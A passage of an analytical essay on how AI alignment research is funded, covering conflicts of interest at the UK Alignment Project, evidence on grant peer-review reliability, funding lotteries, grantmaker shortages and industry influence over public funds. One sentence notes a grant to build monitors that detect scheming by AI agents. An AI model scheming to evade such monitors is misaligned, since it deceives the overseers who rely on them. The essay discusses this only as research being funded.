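The fund has said less about conflicts of interest. One grant went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Bengio also sits on the fund's advisory board, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Other members include the head of Redwood Research and Zico Kolter, who joined OpenAI's board in 2024. There is no sign that any of them influenced a grant improperly, and the fund could hardly find expert advisers without such ties in a field this small. But the government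 describes the board as leading the project, and neither announcement lists who stepped aside from which decisions, though the fund could publish this at no cost.

### How well reviewers predict good research

Most evidence on whether expert reviewers choose well comes from medicine. Clancy's survey of this research, *What does peer review know?*, starts with a study by the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha, who compared the scores reviewers gave more than 130,000 NIH grants with the papers and patents that followed. All the projects had received money, so receiving a grant could not explain why some did better.

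Reviewers' scores predicted results. Grants that scored one standard deviation worse (about 10 points on a 100-point scale) led to papers with 15 per cent fewer citations and to 14 per cent fewer patents. These figures are adjusted for the applicants' earlier publications, so the reviewers were judging more than past records.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, objected that the data included many grants with scores too poor to be funded today. They reanalysed the 102,740 grants that had scored 20 or better (lower is better). When they compared a grant from the more cited half with one from the less cited half, the more cited grant had the better score only 54 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. Even among grants with a perfect score of zero, 17 per cent produced no citations.

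These results conflict less than they seem to. In Fang and colleagues' own figures, a score 10 points better went with about 96 more citations, a large difference given that half the grants had fewer than 128. Part of that difference may reflect changes in citation habits over the years. But citations vary so much between grants that a score is a poor guide to any single project, even if it is useful across thousands of them.

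Fang and colleagues suggested that reviewers could pick out the best fifth of applications, and the agency could then choose among them at random or by its own priorities. Based on their data, if 100 good proposals competed for 50 grants, funding by score would support 29 of the best 50, while a random draw would support 25 on average. Funding four more of the best projects is worthwhile, but it does not justify a very expensive review.

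The Alignment Project funded fewer than one applicant in twelve, so its hardest decisions fell in the range where the NIH's scores were least informative. Its reviewers also had less to guide them than medical reviewers, who can draw on decades of evidence about which kinds of project tend to work.

### How much reviewers disagree

In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier and colleagues asked 43 experienced reviewers to assess 25 real applications. Two scores for the same application were, on average, no closer than two scores for different applications. The NIH had eventually funded all 25, so the sample had no obviously bad proposals, which would have been easier to agree on.

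Reviewers usually agree that bad proposals shouldn't be funded. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether weaker applications deserved funding 81 to 82 per cent of the time, but only 33 to 35 per cent of the time for the best applications. Their scores for weaker applications differed by more, but both scores were usually too poor for the difference to affect whether they agreed on funding.

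The largest recent study is less discouraging. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. Average reliability was between 0.50 and 0.65, below the 0.75 that researchers usually want as a minimum. A score of 1 would mean that all the variation in scores came from differences between applications. Only about 3 per cent of the disagreement came from the stable habits of particular reviewers, so replacing those reviewers would do little to reduce it. Reviewers chosen for their expertise in the subject disagreed slightly more than general panel members.

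That last result does not mean that experts are worse judges, since two people who know little about a subject may agree because the same famous name impresses them both. Experts can also agree closely, as *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports for a large European fellowship scheme in which three experts usually assessed each proposal. But agreement within a panel can be misleading. According to Gigerenzer and colleagues, discussion brings a panel's members closer together while moving different panels further apart.

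More reviewers would make the average score more reliable, but alignment has too few. Hesselberg and colleagues calculate from earlier studies that a funder would need between 6 and 15 reviewers per application to reach a reliability of 0.75. The Alignment Project would therefore need roughly 120 to 300 reviewers for its 101 full proposals if each reviewer read five.

Conflicts of interest make the shortage of reviewers worse. In a hypothetical field of 200 experienced researchers, each of whom has worked closely with 20 of the others, a reviewer picked at random would have about a one in three chance of having worked with someone on a team of four. Only 28 per cent of such teams would get three reviewers with no ties to them. If the funder excludes everyone with a tie, it will rely heavily on reviewers who favour rival research directions or know little about the subject. Hiding applicants'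 names would not help much, because reviewers in a small field can often guess who wrote a proposal.

### Lotteries and staff discretion

A few funders now award some grants partly or entirely at random. New Zealand's Health Research Council was the first major government agency to do so, according to *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020). Its Explorer Grants, which began in 2013, are for unconventional ideas. The council treats every eligible proposal as equally deserving and draws the winners at random (*The troubles with peer review for allocating research funding*). In Germany, the Volkswagen Foundation has tried partly random selection in a scheme that funds 30 to 50 projects a year from about 500 applications.

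The Swiss National Science Foundation used chance more sparingly, drawing lots only when its panels could not choose between applications close to the cut-off. This happened for 8 of 134 applications, according to *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications*. Some panel members had doubts at first, but acceptance grew. Most applicants in New Zealand also accepted random selection.

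A draw would help alignment funders because nobody can lobby it. It would also make additionality easier to measure, because only chance would separate the winners from the losers. Small differences at the cut-off can affect applicants for years. Gigerenzer and colleagues cite a competition in which applicants just above the line later accumulated more than twice as much funding as those just below it.

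But a random draw could pick five projects that depend on the same assumption, or one that would mainly make AI more powerful. Reviewers have to remove harmful proposals beforehand, and the funder may need a separate draw for each research direction.

Staff can take such things into account if the funder lets them choose, and they can also find people who would never have applied. In 2019 Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to a student side project that later became MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. It began with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now trains around 100 people at a time and reports that more than 80 per cent of its former fellows work full-time in AI safety and security. A panel that scored teams on their track record might well have turned it down. However, funders like to tell this story and seldom publish lists of the speculative grants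 that failed.

Staff discretion can lead to favouritism, which is hard to detect when everybody knows everybody. A grantmaker may live with an applicant, have worked for the same employer or hold the same theory. Even an honest grantmaker will find it easier to trust people they already know.

A small field should probably use a mixed system in which staff make the final choice. Outside reviewers, including some from neighbouring subjects such as cryptography and statistics, would first remove technically unsound proposals. Staff would then choose among the rest with the whole portfolio in mind, and record their reasons and their ties to each applicant. Where they had no reason to prefer one proposal to another, they would draw lots. Drawing lots suits grants of a few hundred thousand pounds, but not a grant on the scale of Resolution's, where the choice of leaders matters too much.

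### Keeping people who can judge the research

This arrangement depends on good staff. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the AI Security Institute with attracting top technical people into government, even though it pays less than companies do. The institute reports hiring more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its alignment researchers shaped the Alignment Project's proposals, and the fund offered grantees these researchers' advice throughout each project.

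Several of those researchers, and the UK AI Security Institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, have since left for Resolution, which launched in June. The government said in February that the Alignment Project's second round would open in the summer, but it did not. The institute now thinks it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

The dates alone don't show that the departures stopped the second round. The institute may have wanted to see some results first, since most of the 60 projects were due to last about a year. Ministers may have preferred to spend the money on cyber defence and testing. Researchers may also have left partly because they already expected the programme to shrink. The extra £120m that the institute received in October is more than four times what the first round awarded, so a lack of money need not prevent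 another round. But the institute would still need people who can judge the proposals.

Whatever the cause, applicants who spent the spring preparing for a second round wasted some of their time. Universities will be slower to hire people for alignment research if they can't tell whether a funding call will be repeated. A government can reduce this risk by making sure at least two people know each grant well, and by recording the reasons for its decisions so that a new team can take over.

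Foundations also have too few grantmakers. In March 2026, a former Coefficient Giving employee estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world worked full-time on investigating and recommending AI safety grants. He expected them to direct more than $1bn that year, or roughly $17m to $33m each. These figures are rough, since he spent only about 20 minutes on the estimate, and he was trying to persuade people to become grantmakers. He also described reasonable proposals that the foundation turned down or left waiting because nobody had time to look into them properly.

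This shortage affects what funders choose to support. A grantmaker with $30m to spend and little time will find three grants of $10m much easier to manage than 100 of $300,000. Some large grants may therefore reflect a lack of staff more than a judgement about research. Hiring another ten experienced grantmakers at $300,000 a year each would cost $3m, or 0.3 per cent of $1bn, but it would also require many of the best candidates to stop doing research.

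### Close enough to learn, independent enough to refuse

Peter Evans's *Embedded Autonomy* (1995) compares how the governments of South Korea, Brazil and India tried to build computer industries. The title describes the balance he admired in South Korea's officials, who stayed close to companies without serving them. "Embedded" officials learn from regular contact with companies, while "autonomous" ones have secure careers and loyalties of their own, so they can turn a company down. Officials need both, because they make uninformed decisions without the contact and end up serving the companies without the autonomy.

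The AI Security Institute is strongly embedded with the AI labs. It hires from them, tests their models before release and has recently expanded its research agreement with Google DeepMind. Its autonomy is less secure, partly because its researchers can double their pay by moving to a lab. South Korean officials, by contrast, won their posts through competitive exams and usually stayed for decades. As Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, the institute also has no legal power to make companies share their models, so it relies on the companies' goodwill. It might therefore hesitate to fund research that would embarrass a lab, even if the lab never asked it to hold back.

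OpenAI's £5.6m for the Alignment Project is a mild case of company influence. It is about a fifth of the fund's total, enough for 12 average grants. OpenAI accepted the fund's existing selection process, and experts had already reviewed the proposals. A separate nonprofit, Renaissance Philanthropy, helps to administer the grant. The fund's rules let each funder score applications by its own criteria, so OpenAI agreed to less influence than it might have had. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also back the fund, and the institute has not published whether any of them scored applications by their own criteria.

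A donor can influence a fund without choosing a single project. If the institute hoped for another £5.6m from OpenAI, it would have a reason to avoid annoying the company in the next round. Applicants would too, and some might decide not to propose a study of whether OpenAI's safety claims are true. The institute could reduce both effects by accepting company money only as multi-year commitments that the company can't withdraw, and by reserving part of the fund for checking what companies say about their own models. Whether it ever funds work that a donor dislikes would be a better test of its independence than its press releases.

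Much larger sums are now involved. OpenAI and Anthropic will together provide up to £200m in resources for Britain's new AI biosecurity laboratory, and the government will provide £100m, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). The laboratory is not an alignment project, and "resources" may well mean computing and access to models, valued at the companies' own prices. But a government that depends on two companies for up to two thirds of a national laboratory's resources will find it harder to be strict with them elsewhere.

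In the United States, companies have a more direct role in AI Forge. Eight of them helped to agree on its list of challenges. DARPA also plans a forum in which industry, universities and government will "identify, fund, and manage" the projects, with a nonprofit as administrator. Companies may therefore help to choose the research as well as the topics.

AI companies are worth involving because they know where current methods fail, can give universities access to advanced models, and would have to use the results. But some of the challenges concern the tests that officials will rely on to decide whether an AI system is safe to use. DARPA tells companies that the programme will let them "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future systems. A company that helps to manage this research could favour tests that its own models already pass. DARPA could avoid most of this danger and still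 draw on the companies' knowledge by letting them advise on every project but not vote on those that concern testing.

Companies can also fund outside research through a body of their own. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, runs the AI Safety Fund. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients sharing more than $5m, an average of roughly £340,000 each, which is about three quarters of the Alignment Project's average. Apollo Research, for example, received money to build monitors that detect scheming by AI agents. This work is useful, but nobody outside the industry can overrule the companies' view of what needs studying, so such a fund can't replace a public one.

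Resolution's founders sought independence differently. They considered joining a lab, which would have made it easier to get access to models, but decided against it. If their research finds only obstacles to alignment, they expect it to be easier to say so loudly from outside. They also think that safety research inside the labs has narrowed to too few approaches. Resolution still hopes that labs will let it use their best models, so it partly shares the institute's problem.

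### Two objections to public money

Some free-market critics consider capture unavoidable. *Welcome to the Machine*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute's attack on an OpenAI proposal for a new industrial policy for AI, argues that research subsidies, government test centres, standards boards and public-private partnerships tend to favour a handful of dominant firms, because large companies can afford the paperwork and have the contacts. On this view, alarm about AI can be good for the biggest labs' business. The essay calls for the government to stop subsidising preferred technologies and leave risk to insurers, contracts and competition.

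This criticism fits AI Forge's forum and the British biosecurity laboratory fairly well, since a start-up could not buy itself a similar place. It is much weaker against the Alignment Project's grants, which went to outside researchers in fields such as mathematics and economics. A small lab can use their published results as freely as OpenAI can. Insurance and contracts also work best for harms common enough to price and small enough for somebody to pay for, which is not true of the worst outcomes that alignment researchers worry about.

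The other objection comes from some alignment researchers, who would rather have no public funding at all because they think it would ruin the research. They argue that politicians can't judge alignment work, so they would follow whoever counted as an expert. A large budget would attract people with projects that were about alignment only in name. Once those people were a majority, they would review the papers, award the grants and train the students, and their idea of good work would become the standard. Cancer research could survive a good deal of useless work because clinical trials eventually showed which treatments helped, but alignment has no equivalent of a trial.

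Other researchers reply that this argument is about size and poor feedback and has little to do with who pays. They say private funders also rely on superficial signs of quality and rarely examine the technical details. Governments have long paid for very specialised work without ruining it, and France's strength in pure mathematics owes a lot to permanent, publicly funded posts. The critics can answer that mathematicians can check one another's proofs, whereas an alignment paper may contain a correct proof that has nothing to do with real AI systems.

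The critics are right that money can arrive faster than anyone can judge how to use it. The Alignment Project was far below the scale they fear, with £27m for 60 projects, and it turned away more than 700 applicants. Their warning applies at least as well to private money. If even a small part of the wealth from Anthropic's listing goes to alignment, the same few dozen grantmakers will have to spend it, and donors may press them to spend it quickly. A funder facing that pressure should increase its budget for new grants only as fast as its ability to check old ones. It can put the rest into a reserve, or into training more people to review proposals and run tests.
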